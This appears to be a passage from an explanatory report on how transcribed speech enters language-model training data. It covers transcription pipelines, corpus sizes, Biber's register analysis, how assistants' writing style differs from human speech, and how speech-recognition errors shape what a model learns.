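# What training on transcribed speech would change about language model behavior and values

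## How recorded speech becomes training text, and how much exists

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. Most of that text began as writing, such as web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. But people talk far more than they write, and a growing share of their talk ends up in recordings that software can turn into text, such as lectures, podcasts, news broadcasts and video commentary. A model trained on a great deal of this material might write in another style, flatter its users more or less, lean towards other opinions, or respond differently to the training meant to make it safe. Nobody is known to have published the direct test, which would compare the values of two models that are alike except that one learned from speech and the other from web text. Any answer therefore has to draw on studies of transcripts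 and experiments on other kinds of data.

### The stages of training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually comes next more probable. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) credits this stage with teaching a model the structure of language and broad knowledge about the world.

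Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of an interview, it will write a plausible second half in the manner of the interviews in its training data. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts paired with the responses they want. In preference training, they use judgments of which of two responses is better. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a correct solution, often follows. All of these stages build on habits and knowledge that the base model already has, so the makeup of the pretraining text could show in the finished assistant.

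The data mix is the share of the training text that comes from each source. Developers choose these shares, which need not match the sizes of the sources, because a developer can repeat a small source several times and use only a fraction of a large one. Any claim about the effect of speech therefore applies to a particular share of the mix, and a result at half a percent may not hold at a third.

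### From recording to tokens

The choice of recordings does much to determine what kind of speech a model is trained on. Pelloin, Dary and colleagues (2022), in *ASR-Generated Text for Language Model Pre-training Applied to Speech Tasks*, used 350,000 hours of French television and radio from INA, the national audiovisual archive. They took news channels from 6 a.m. to midnight, plus morning radio news and the evening news on general channels, and they warn that the result leans heavily towards news. Kandpal and colleagues used YouTube, where uploaders often attach an open license to work that is not theirs. The team therefore handpicked more than 2,000 channels that publish original speech under CC BY, which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. Their collection includes lectures, tutorials, product reviews and vlogs.

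Software then finds the stretches of speech and drops the music and silence. This is usually called voice activity detection, and Xiaomi's LLM-Core team lists it among the steps in *MiMo-Audio* (2025), its report on a model that handles both sound and text.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then turns the sound into words. Kandpal and colleagues used Whisper, a common choice that OpenAI released in 2022. Recognizers differ in what they write down. The older system that Pelloin and colleagues ran had a fixed vocabulary of 160,000 words and produced lower-case text without punctuation. On three French broadcast tests, its word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by words spoken) was between 8.8 and 12.1 percent. Such errors matter a good deal for what a model learns, and so does the tidying that newer recognizers do by default.

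Many of the captions that a developer could download instead of running speech recognition are themselves machine output, as Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) point out in *OLMoASR*. They collected 3 million hours of English audio from the public internet, with 17 million transcripts. After checking for signs of machine transcription, such as text all in capitals or repeated lines, and comparing the supposedly manual transcripts with new machine ones, they kept 1 million hours. They were training a speech recognizer, which mismatched audio and text badly harm, so a developer who wanted only the text could probably keep more.

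Diarization, which marks who said which words, is optional. Without it, the model receives a conversation as one stream in which a question and its answer run together. Pelloin and colleagues did diarize, partly because their text had no full stops, and they treated each speaker's turn as a sentence. That gave 51 million segments averaging about 69 words, which is long for a turn in conversation but about what one would expect from newsreaders. Kandpal and colleagues describe transcription with Whisper and don't mention diarization.

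Developers filter out material they consider unfit for training. For the YouTube transcripts in the Common Pile, the team checked that the text was in English and met a minimum length, used a classifier to filter toxic language, and masked e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The collection shrank from 21.5 to 18.6 gigabytes. Xiaomi goes further in assessing content. In *MiMo-Audio*, a model scores each transcript for conversational quality, knowledge density and logical reasoning, and the team uses the scores to decide what to sample. Such scores would tend to favor lectures over casual conversations between friends, even if the developer didn't intend this.

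Recorded speech also contains many duplicates, because broadcasters rerun programs and people upload popular clips many times. *Pantagruel* (2026), which presents a set of French text and speech models, started with 473,000 hours of INA broadcasts from 113 channels and removed 154,000 hours (33 percent) in two deduplication steps, one of which removed recordings that also appear in standard tests. The developers trained on the audio itself, but transcripts would contain the same repeats. For text, Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90 percent of their 20-grams, which are runs of twenty consecutive units such as words. Speech recognition errors can cause this rule to miss duplicates. Suppose the transcripts of two uploads of the same talk differ in one word per hundred, at random. Only about 82 percent of the twenty-word runs would match (0.99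 to the power of 20), so both copies would stay in the training data.

A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are character strings from a fixed list. The list for the Common Pile has 64,000 entries. Developers build the list from sample text, so it reflects the kind of language in the sample. The list that Pelloin and colleagues built from their transcripts shared just 52 percent of its entries with the tokenizer of an existing French model trained mostly on web pages.

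The last step is to mix the sources. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on individual sources, compared them on benchmarks of knowledge and commonsense reasoning, and used judgment to set the weights from the results. Most of the smaller sources appeared six times in the mix. The YouTube transcripts appeared once and made up 4.7 billion tokens, or 0.47 percent of the trillion-token mix used to train the team's model, Comma. Hansard, the official record of debate in the United Kingdom's parliaments, is also speech of a sort, though people edit it into orderly prose. It is about half the size of the YouTube part, but it appeared six times and made up 1.44 percent of the mix. For the last stretch of training, the team kept only sources it considered high in quality, which excluded both YouTube and Hansard.

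### Who has trained on speech so far

In the best-known case, the *New York Times* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video to train GPT-4. According to the story's opening, which OODA Loop's *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I* reproduces, OpenAI ran out of reputable English text in late 2021 and built Whisper to get new conversational text from YouTube. Some employees discussed whether this broke YouTube's rules, according to three people with knowledge of the conversations. Gizmodo adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly helped collect the videos. Fortune (2024) also gives the figure as over a million hours, and relays the claim that Google did the same for its own model. The headline of Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio* overstates the figure in its own text, which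 is about one million. All of these accounts rely on the *Times* investigation. OpenAI has never documented the transcription or published GPT-4's data mix, so outsiders don't know how it filtered or weighted the transcripts.

The open collections are easier to examine. Makaryan's *Transcribing YouTube Videos for LLM Training* reports that YouTube-Commons, released by the French startup Pleias, holds over two million transcripts and nearly 30 billion words. Princeton University's catalog entry lists more than 400,000 channels. The word count seems high, since it averages about 15,000 words per video, or well over an hour and a half of talk, while videos in the Common Pile average about 26 minutes. The catalog lists both an original and a translated language for each transcript, so the total very likely includes machine translations of the same talk, which would make the amount of original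 speech much smaller. Kandpal and colleagues left YouTube-Commons out of the Common Pile because they did not trust its licensing information. They instead collected 1.1 million videos, with more than 470,000 hours of content, from channels they had checked.

The disclosures of 2025 mostly concern models that take in sound as well as text. Xiaomi reports over 100 million hours of speech for *MiMo-Audio*, from podcasts, audiobooks, news, interviews and conference recordings. In the first stage of training, the model took in 1.2 trillion text tokens and 1.4 trillion speech-related tokens, but it was trained to predict only the text, some of which was transcript. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B, a text model, on podcasts in which stretches of audio alternate with their automatic transcripts. Its developers preferred podcasts because clean recordings give more reliable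 transcripts. They also found natural speech low in knowledge density, so they added high-quality written text read aloud by software.

Neither project isolates the effect that transcripts would have on a text model, because audio tokens carry tone and timing that transcripts lack. But both show that a laboratory can now assemble far more speech than the GPT-4 report described. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not publicly disclosed what share of the text in their current training sets is transcribed speech.

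### What an hour of speech is worth in tokens

People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens at three quarters of a word per token. A million hours is about 9 billion words, or 12 billion tokens.

Two of the corpora can be used to check that rate. The French one has 3.5 billion words from 350,000 hours, which is 10,000 words an hour, or about 167 a minute. That rate is high because newsreaders speak quickly and rarely pause. The Common Pile's YouTube part had about 11,500 tokens an hour before filtering, assuming its 21.5 gigabytes held as many tokens per byte as the finished version. So 12,000 tokens an hour is a reasonable estimate for both kinds of material.

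| Collection | Hours | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pelloin and colleagues, French broadcasts | 350,000 | 4.7 billion (from the word count) |
| Kandpal and colleagues, YouTube | 470,000 | 4.7 billion after filtering |
| GPT-4, as reported | over 1 million | 12 billion (at 12,000 an hour) |
| Ngo and colleagues, before filtering | 3 million | 36 billion (at 12,000 an hour) |
| *MiMo-Audio* | over 100 million | 1.2 trillion (at 12,000 an hour) |

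The YouTube transcripts made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-4's training set, if the set held 6.5 trillion tokens, as the blog Educating Silicon estimates in a 2024 survey of the world's text. That figure is uncertain because it rests on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which called it speculative and derived it from secondhand reports that the model was trained on 13 trillion tokens in all, going through the text twice. By the same estimate, even if OpenAI had used the transcripts ten times, they would have supplied under 1 percent of the training tokens. GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence for or against the idea that training on speech changes a model.

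### How much recorded speech exists

Educating Silicon also estimated the stock of publicly available audio as of 2024, assuming speech averages 140 words a minute. The five figures are based on very different kinds of evidence.

| Source | Main assumptions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 14.7 billion public videos averaging 615 seconds; a quarter of them useful | 7 trillion |
| TikTok | about 250 billion videos of 35 to 40 seconds; 18 percent with speech | 4.9 trillion |
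| Podcasts | 100 million episodes of 40 minutes | 0.75 trillion |
| Radio | a guess at what scattered archives hold | 0.6 trillion |
| Television | a guess, with high uncertainty | 0.07 trillion |

The sum is about 13 trillion tokens. YouTube's contribution depends mostly on the fraction of videos counted as useful. The academic study behind the video count found spoken language in the first minute of 54 percent of videos and a person talking to the camera in 18 percent, while the blog's author used 25 percent. YouTube would yield 5 trillion tokens at 18 percent and about 15 trillion at 54 percent. The TikTok estimate uses YouTube's 18 percent because no better figure was available. None of the totals allows for duplicates, and if a third of the material were lost to deduplication, as with the INA broadcasts, 13 trillion would fall to about 9 trillion. The stock also keeps growing. When the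 blog's author wrote, people were posting 70 billion TikTok videos a year, which would add about 1.4 trillion tokens annually on the same assumptions.

All the public speech in the table would come to about 13 trillion tokens, a bit more than a third of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI puts the effective stock of public text written by people at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the speech total is only about 4 percent of the central figure. However, Epoch adjusted its estimate for quality and for the fact that models can usefully train on the same text more than once, and the speech total has neither adjustment. The adjustment for repetition alone raised Epoch's estimate two- to fivefold. It would raise the speech total to between 27 and 67 trillion tokens, before any deduction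 for quality, which might well be large for speech.

Developers transcribe speech for training partly because they expect to run out of written text. Epoch AI gives an 80 percent chance that training sets will use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, and counts learning from other kinds of data among the likely ways to keep improving models after that.

There is no accepted threshold for calling a source a major part of a training set. As a rough guide, Comma's mix was 13 percent code, 13.5 percent text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and just under 9 percent openly licensed web pages, so a tenth seems a reasonable threshold. In a training set the size of Qwen3's, a tenth is 3.6 trillion tokens, or 300 million hours of speech. That is about 300 times what OpenAI reportedly transcribed and roughly half the useful speech on YouTube by the blog's estimate. Xiaomi's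 100 million hours would make up about 3 percent of such a set if used once and a tenth if repeated three times. A developer training a smaller model on a trillion tokens would need only about 8 million hours to reach a tenth. A training mix with a large share of speech is therefore feasible, at least for companies that can get the recordings, but there is no public evidence that any leading text-only model has been trained on one.

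### Public talk, private talk and who may use them

The totals above cover only public recordings, which are either scripted or spontaneous. In scripted speech, such as news bulletins, audiobooks and prepared addresses, someone wrote the words first, so the transcript is largely written prose. Spontaneous public speech, as in most podcasts, interviews and livestreams, is made up on the spot, but for an audience. Private speech, such as phone calls, meetings and whatever a wearable recorder picks up over a day, has no audience beyond the participants. It is also by far the largest kind. Educating Silicon puts all human communication at around 150 trillion tokens a day, over ten times the entire stock of public audio, though most of it is never recorded. Researchers work with very small samples of private speech. The annotated French corpus on which Pelloin and colleagues tested their models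 includes family dinners and work meetings, and totals about 192,000 words, or some 21 hours of talk.

Copyright and platform terms limit access to public speech. Broadcasters hold archives of mostly scripted material and can make deals over them, as INA did with the developers of *Pantagruel*. Spontaneous speech belongs to many separate creators, and most of it sits on platforms that forbid copying. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in 2024 that its terms do not let anyone download transcripts, Gizmodo reports. OpenAI's reported position, according to Techzine, is that its use was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The creators' lawsuits have so far mainly concerned video generators. In October 2026 a federal judge let a group of creators go ahead with a claim against Apple, and MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*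 (2026) describes the case as being about models that turn text into video. Law360's earlier *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*, apparently about the same suit, refers to "large language model products", so the complaint may reach further. Video generators are also the subject of the suits against Amazon, covered in Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*, and Nvidia, covered in Cole's *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation* (2024). A ruling on video generators would not settle whether a company may transcribe a public video and train a text model on the words, a question still open in late 2026.

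Consent is the first legal obstacle to using private speech, ahead of copyright. Many jurisdictions require one or all parties to a call to agree to the recording. Epoch AI left private data out of its estimate because legal problems make large-scale use unlikely and the data is split among companies with competing interests. Its example was instant messages, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to calls. Companies that already transcribe private speech for their customers, such as makers of meeting software and wearable recorders, are best placed to use it, and they can ask users for permission in their terms of service. But wearable recorders also pick up the people users talk to, who haven't agreed to those terms.

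## How speech differs from web prose in words, grammar and information

A phone call between two sisters and a television news bulletin are both speech, but only the bulletin reads much like a newspaper when transcribed. Linguists explain such differences by register, a variety of language tied to a situation of use. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation as including the purpose, the audience, the mode (spoken or written) and the circumstances in which people produce the words. Someone talking to a friend has to find the next word at once and can rely on shared memories, while someone writing for strangers can revise but has to spell things out. Adding speech to a training set therefore changes its mixture of registers by an amount that depends on which speech the developer adds.

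### How linguists measure register

The usual method is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. A University of Bamberg teaching page, *Dimensions of English*, reproduces his main results. Biber started with about 500 published texts in 15 genres, 87 transcripts of spoken English and a set of letters. In each text he counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and nouns, and converted the counts to rates so that he could compare long texts with short ones.

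He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together from one text to the next. Each feature gets a loading, a number that shows how closely it follows the group. Biber interpreted the groups only after this step, by working out what purpose the features in each one share. He found seven groups, though later studies often drop the weakest.

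The largest group became the dimension of "involved versus informational production". Private verbs, which report thoughts and feelings others can't observe ("think", "know"), have the highest loading, at 0.96. The omission of "that" (as in "I think he left") loads at 0.91, contractions at 0.90, and present-tense verbs and the word "you" at 0.86 each. First person pronouns load at 0.74 and hedges such as "kind of" at 0.58. Nouns load negatively, at −0.80, as do long words (−0.58), prepositions and varied vocabulary (both −0.54), and adjectives placed before nouns (−0.47).

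To score a new text, an analyst expresses each rate in standard deviations above or below the average of Biber's corpus, adds up the figures for the involved features and subtracts those for the informational ones. A text with contractions two standard deviations above average gains two points. If its nouns are one standard deviation below average, it gains one more. The average scores in the Bamberg chart are roughly these:

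| Register | Mode | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone and face-to-face conversation | spoken | 35 |
| Personal letters | written | just under 20 |
| Spontaneous speeches, public conversations, interviews | spoken | 15 to 20 |
| Prepared speeches | spoken | just above 0 |
| Broadcasts | spoken | −4 |
| Editorials, popular magazines, writing on hobbies | written | −10 |
| News reports, academic prose | written | −15 |
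| Official documents | written | below −15 |

Biber's corpus is older than the web, but its news reports, editorials and hobby magazines are probably the nearest equivalents to much of what a web crawl collects, although forum posts and personal blogs would likely score higher. If so, private conversation is some 45 to 50 points away from typical web prose, while a prepared speech is only 10 to 20.

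### Preferences and rates

*Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) gives frequencies for some of these features. In samples of 1,000 clauses that could begin with "that", speakers in conversation left the word out 86 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for newspaper writers and 6 percent for academics.

He also warns against confusing speakers' preference for a form with how often they use it. Speakers chose forms like "the car's door" over "the door of the car" 60 percent of the time in one spoken corpus, while writers did so 36 percent of the time in a written one. Yet conversation contains only about 800 possessives with 's per million words, compared with 2,300 in academic writing and 9,000 in newspapers, because speech has far fewer constructions that attach one noun to another. In pretraining, a model would learn both the preference, which affects which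 form it uses, and the rate, which affects how often it produces such a phrase at all.

Common words also combine with different words in speech and in writing. In conversation, "have" goes with lunch, fun, trouble, kids and no idea, while in informational writing it goes with effects, implications, advantages and evidence. A model trained on more speech would therefore learn somewhat different associations for the same verb, reflecting differences in subject matter as well as style.

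### One explanation, written twice

Each of the invented passages below explains in 70 words why a car's tire-pressure light comes on in winter. The first imitates a transcript of someone explaining this to a friend, after software has removed the "ums".

> So I think what happens is, you know, it gets cold and the air in your tires kind of shrinks. It doesn't leak out or anything, it's just, it takes up less room. So you come out in the morning and that little light's on, and you think you've got a puncture. I thought I did, last year. But you don't, you just put some air in and you're fine.

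The second imitates a web article.

Cold weather reduces tire pressure because air contracts as it cools. A typical passenger tire loses about one pound per square inch for every 10°F drop, so a sudden overnight freeze can trigger the dashboard warning light even if the tires are undamaged. Drivers should check the pressure before the first trip of the day and restore it to the level on the manufacturer's door label.

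| Feature | Spoken | Web article |
|---|---|---|
| First and second person pronouns, including "your" | 11 | 0 |
| Contractions | 6 | 0 |
| Private verbs, including "know" in "you know" | 4 | 0 |
| Omitted "that" after "think" | 3 | 0 |
| Hedges ("kind of", "or anything"; "about") | 2 | 1 |
| Nouns | 8 | 26 |
| Adjectives before nouns, without "last" and "first" | 1 | 6 |
| Clauses | 18 | 7 |
| Average words per clause | 3.9 | 10 |
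| Lexical density | 33% | 56% |

Lexical density is the share of words that carry content (here nouns, adjectives and main verbs) rather than words such as "the", "it" and "so". At these densities, a speaker needs about 1.7 times as many words as the article to supply as many content words. The article fits in a rate of pressure loss and an instruction on where to find the right level. *MOSS-Speech* found this low knowledge density in natural speech.

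Unlike the article, the spoken version describes the mistake a driver is likely to make on seeing the light, and the speaker admits to having made it. The two passages are near the extremes, and a chatty blog post or a lecture from notes would fall between them.

### Lectures, scripts, interviews and private talk

Personal letters score higher on involvement than interviews, so register doesn't depend only on whether a text is spoken or written. Interviews and public discussions usually have an informational purpose, but the participants must still speak in real time, which may explain their middling scores. A lecture improvised from notes would probably score like the spontaneous speeches, and one read from a text like the prepared speeches. Scripted video should score near prepared speeches or lower, and a loose podcast between friends should score closer to private conversation, though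 having an audience may lower its score.

Private talk varies too. *Telephone interactions* uses Biber's method to compare face-to-face conversation with call-center conversations, calls between friends and family, and calls on a set topic. It attributes much of the variation to the speakers' task and to the telephone itself. A large archive of customer-service calls would therefore be a poor substitute for recordings of family life.

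Biber's other dimensions separate kinds of speech that look similar on the first. One measures how much a text depends on its physical setting, with lower scores meaning more dependence. Official documents score about 7, conversation between −4 and −5, and broadcasts about −9, because a sports commentator can say "this near side" to people who are watching the same field. YouTube tutorials and product reviews must contain many similar references. The transcript keeps "this one here" without the picture, so a model has to predict words about objects that the text never identifies. "That little light" in the invented example is a mild case.

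Speeches, whether spontaneous or prepared, also differ from conversation in using many "that" clauses to express the speaker's attitude.

Developers who want only scripted or only spontaneous speech need a way to sort recordings. In *Classification of Spontaneous and Scripted Speech for Multilingual Audio*, Elisha, McDowell and colleagues (2024) built a classifier on top of Whisper, a speech recognizer. They started with 4,000 of the most streamed podcast shows on Spotify, which human experts had labeled by format. From these they got nearly 700 scripted episodes and just over 1,230 spontaneous ones, in 15 languages. The classifier scores 30-second snippets of an episode and takes the median as the episode's score. Given a random scripted episode and a random spontaneous one, it ranks them correctly about 95 percent of the time.

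With a fixed cutoff, the classifier recognized 95 percent of the spontaneous episodes but only 77 percent of the scripted ones. In a collection with the same proportions of spontaneous and scripted episodes, about 12 percent of those it passed as spontaneous would be scripted. These figures are for fairly clear cases, because the team left out formats it considered ambiguous, including interviews. Simpler classifiers that used a standard set of acoustic measurements did well on podcasts but fell to about chance on two other collections. All of these methods need audio, so a developer who has downloaded only captions cannot use them.

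### How current assistants write

Assistants write at the informational end of the scale, even when a user asks for something else. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including podcast transcripts and television scripts. They asked for 500 more words in the same style and compared the result with how the human text continued. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate.

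The study also compared versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model, before and after post-training. The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the post-trained ones had the same noun-heavy style as GPT-4o. Model size made little difference. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found much the same with a similar method and 16 models. Most models shifted texts from involved towards informational, and a base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style in English most closely. Human texts also become more informational as they go on, but the benchmark allows for this by comparing the first and second halves of each one.

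Both of those studies gave the model a sample to continue. Nieth and colleagues instead described a situation to seven open post-trained models, with details such as the speakers and the topic, and asked for a conversation. All seven wrote conversations that were less involved than recordings of everyday British talk and overused formal constructions such as "the person to whom I spoke". Including up to three real conversations in the prompt helped only slightly.

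The same shift appears when people write with an assistant's help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50 percent fewer pronouns, 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. When people revised a text themselves, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent.

Newer models still write this way, and some of their habits have become stranger. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in chat, coding and essays. All nine used rare word sequences more often than human writers did, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally need a living one ("this asymmetry bites"). Most also put more nouns in front of other nouns. The human baseline for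 chat was film and television subtitles, which are scripted dialogue, so a comparison with real conversation might well show a larger gap.

In chat, most of these models also tended to drop the optional "that" from phrases such as "a name he'd never hear". They combined this with stacked nouns and rare phrases, and Clark and colleagues explain all of these as compression. They suspect that training on mathematics, code and reasoning rewards correct answers but does little to reward clarity. To test the idea, they fine-tuned a model with a penalty for length. The model then used the shorter of two equivalent constructions more often, including constructions that were absent from the fine-tuning. Dropping "that" could be mistaken for a habit of speech if it were considered alone, which is a good reason to judge register by groups of features, as Biber did.

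### What more speech would change

The features most likely to change in a base model are those that differ most between speech and web prose. The model would probably use more "I" and "you", more contractions, more private verbs such as "think" and "feel", shorter clauses and fewer nouns. The everyday associations it has for common words should also change. It should refer more often to things outside the text, which would be a defect in most written answers.

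A shift in an average is a poor guide to how the model will write in a given case. Suppose a developer replaces a tenth of a newspaper-like training set with conversation, and clauses that could take "that" are equally common in both. The overall rate of omitting "that" would rise from 27 percent to about 33 percent. But a base model infers the register from its prompt, so it would still omit "that" far more often in a conversation than in a news report. Extra speech should therefore matter most where the prompt leaves the register unclear, or where the model has to imitate a kind of talk that was rare in its earlier training data.

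Post-training would probably override much of this in an assistant. The base versions of Llama 3 continued human texts, some of them spoken, with roughly human grammar, and the post-trained versions did this much less well. So a lack of speech in pretraining is a poor explanation for the noun-heavy style, and adding speech there is unlikely to fix it. Clark and colleagues also found that in Olmo, an open family of models, most of the unusual features increased from the base model to the instruction-following model and again to the reasoning model.

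Developers have some control over the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, on nearly every measure. When Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko fine-tuned models on a collection of tweets, the differences from human tweets shrank greatly, according to *llm style*, Alex Reinhart's annotated list of research. A modest set of conversational examples in supervised fine-tuning may therefore change an assistant's grammar more than a much larger amount of speech in pretraining. Effects of pretraining on speech would be more likely to survive when a user asks for dialogue or casual writing, and in word associations that post-training seldom touches. This last point is a guess, since none of these studies varied the amount of speech in pretraining.

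### Machine influence on recent speech

Speech is appealing as training data partly because people produce it without a machine's help. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is still true. The latest version covers podcasts up to April 2026. The team began with about 1.4 million English-language episodes and kept those with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice. In an earlier collection, a similar filter kept 60 to 75 percent of episodes in most categories, but 41 percent in science and technology and 16 percent in religion and spirituality, where single speakers dominate.

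A second filter checked for spontaneity. Human raters had scored clips from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous) based on signs such as fillers, repetitions and hesitations, and the team trained an audio classifier on their ratings. It agreed with held-out ratings about 90 percent of the time. The team kept episodes that scored above 3, which left 824,634 episodes totaling 737,083 hours. They transcribed all of them with the same software so that differences between transcription programs would not be mistaken for changes in how people talk.

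To find the words that ChatGPT favors, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit human texts and measured which words became more common. For each word, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of words that the models neither favor nor avoid. They chose the combination because its use closely tracked the favored word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any gap that opened between the two after the release is the estimated effect.

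Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology episodes than its control predicted (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 63 percent). The estimated increases were 32 percent for education, with weaker statistical support, and 31 percent for business, and there was little sign of a rise in sports. Of the 36 words most characteristic of the models' output, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically credible margin. The effect disappeared when the team reran the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

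The rise of "delve" later reversed. By early 2026, use of the word was 15 percent below its control in science and technology and 35 percent below it in a sample from all categories. Speakers may have begun to avoid the word after the press made it famous as a mark of AI, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that speakers pick up such words from chatbots. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's word choices. The experiment took place in one sitting, so it cannot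 show how long the habit lasts.

The measured influence of language models on spontaneous speech is small for a training set. "Delve" is a rare word, so even a 44 percent rise in the number of episodes that contain it changes very few tokens. The study measured vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether people have started to use more nouns or participial clauses when they talk. Recent writing is more affected, because a writer can paste whole paragraphs from a chatbot. *llm style* reports that Gross, Shvadron and Zhang found AI writing in 29 percent of the American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and in none filed before 2023. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts of various types and concluded that language models are making writing styles more alike, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

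Scripted recordings have no such protection. If a presenter reads out a script that a chatbot wrote, or software narrates it, the transcript is labeled as speech but has the grammar of machine prose, so a model that trains on it learns little about how people talk. The spontaneity filter should remove most of this material. It might still pass a generated conversation with two synthetic voices and realistic hesitations, since it checks for those signs. A developer can avoid the problem by using only recordings from before the end of 2022, but would then lose everything people have posted since.

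## What speech recognition removes, alters and invents

Even talk from before 2022, free of any chatbot's influence, reaches a language model through another machine, the speech recognizer. A short formula shows how this affects what the model learns:

P(t) = Σ_s P(s) · P_ASR(t | s)

Here s is a stretch of speech as people produced it, including its pauses, tone and overlaps, and P(s) is how often such speech occurs in the recordings. P_ASR(t | s) is the probability that the recognizer outputs the transcript t for the speech s. Σ_s adds the products P_ASR(t | s)P(s) over every s that could lead to the same transcript. The result, P(t), is how often that transcript occurs in the training data, which a language model learns to predict. The model learns about the speakers' own habits, P(s), only from the recognizer's output.

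*Beyond WER* (2026), a study of accented conversation, gives a typical error as an example: the recognizer transcribes "tea break" as "the break". Suppose the people in a collection of recordings say "tea break" 100 times and "the break" 300 times, and the recognizer's only error is to transcribe "tea break" as "the break" 30 percent of the time. The transcripts will contain "tea break" 70 times and "the break" 330 times. A model that fits them perfectly will learn those proportions, and more recordings would not correct it, because the same recognizer would make the same error in them.

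Many recognizers are a kind of language model. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues call the part of Whisper that writes the text an "audio-conditional language model", because it predicts each token from both the sound and the text so far. They trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and tried to remove machine-made transcripts so that it would not learn "transcript-ese", the limited style of older recognizers. A developer who trains a language model on Whisper's output risks teaching it Whisper's style in the same way.

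### Counting the errors

The word error rate (WER) treats all words alike. Suppose someone says "Ask Anil to move the meeting to ten past four" and the transcript reads "Ask Neil to move the meeting up to past four". Scoring software looks for the smallest number of changes that separates the two. Here "Neil" replaces "Anil" (a substitution), "ten" is missing (a deletion) and "up" is extra (an insertion). With S, D and I for these three counts and N for the number of words spoken, the rate is

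WER = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30 percent.

The transcript has the wrong person and the wrong time, but it would have scored the same if the recognizer had instead dropped "the" and both instances of "to". It also reads well, so nothing in the text would alert a reader or a filter to the errors.

Speech recognizers in 2026 make very few mistakes on clean recordings of people reading aloud and many more on spontaneous talk. The figures below come from three reports. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) covers a recognizer built on a Tencent language model. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen open systems on role-played customer calls in 14 accents, where Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR did best. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a system that transcribes people while they are still talking, so it has less context.

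| Speech | Recognizer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | Hy ASR 3.0 | 1.2% |
| TED talks | Hy ASR 3.0 | 2.4% |
| Podcasts and YouTube | Hy ASR 3.0 | 8.3% |
| Call-center dialogues | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 7.4–8.3% |
| Meetings in English | NemotronLabs VoiceChat | 13.5–15.3% |
| Meetings in Mandarin, close microphone | Hy ASR 3.0 | 5.5% of characters |
| Meetings in Mandarin, distant microphone | Hy ASR 3.0 | 21.5% of characters |

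Beck and colleagues recorded each speaker on a separate channel, mostly in quiet homes, which makes their dialogues easier to transcribe than most meetings. They also found that accuracy depends heavily on how a developer divides the audio. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 10.7 percent when people had marked where each utterance began and ended, and 42.9 percent when software cut the recordings every 30 seconds. A developer who processes millions of hours can't mark utterances by hand, so the transcripts in a training set may have higher error rates than the published ones.

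### What drops out

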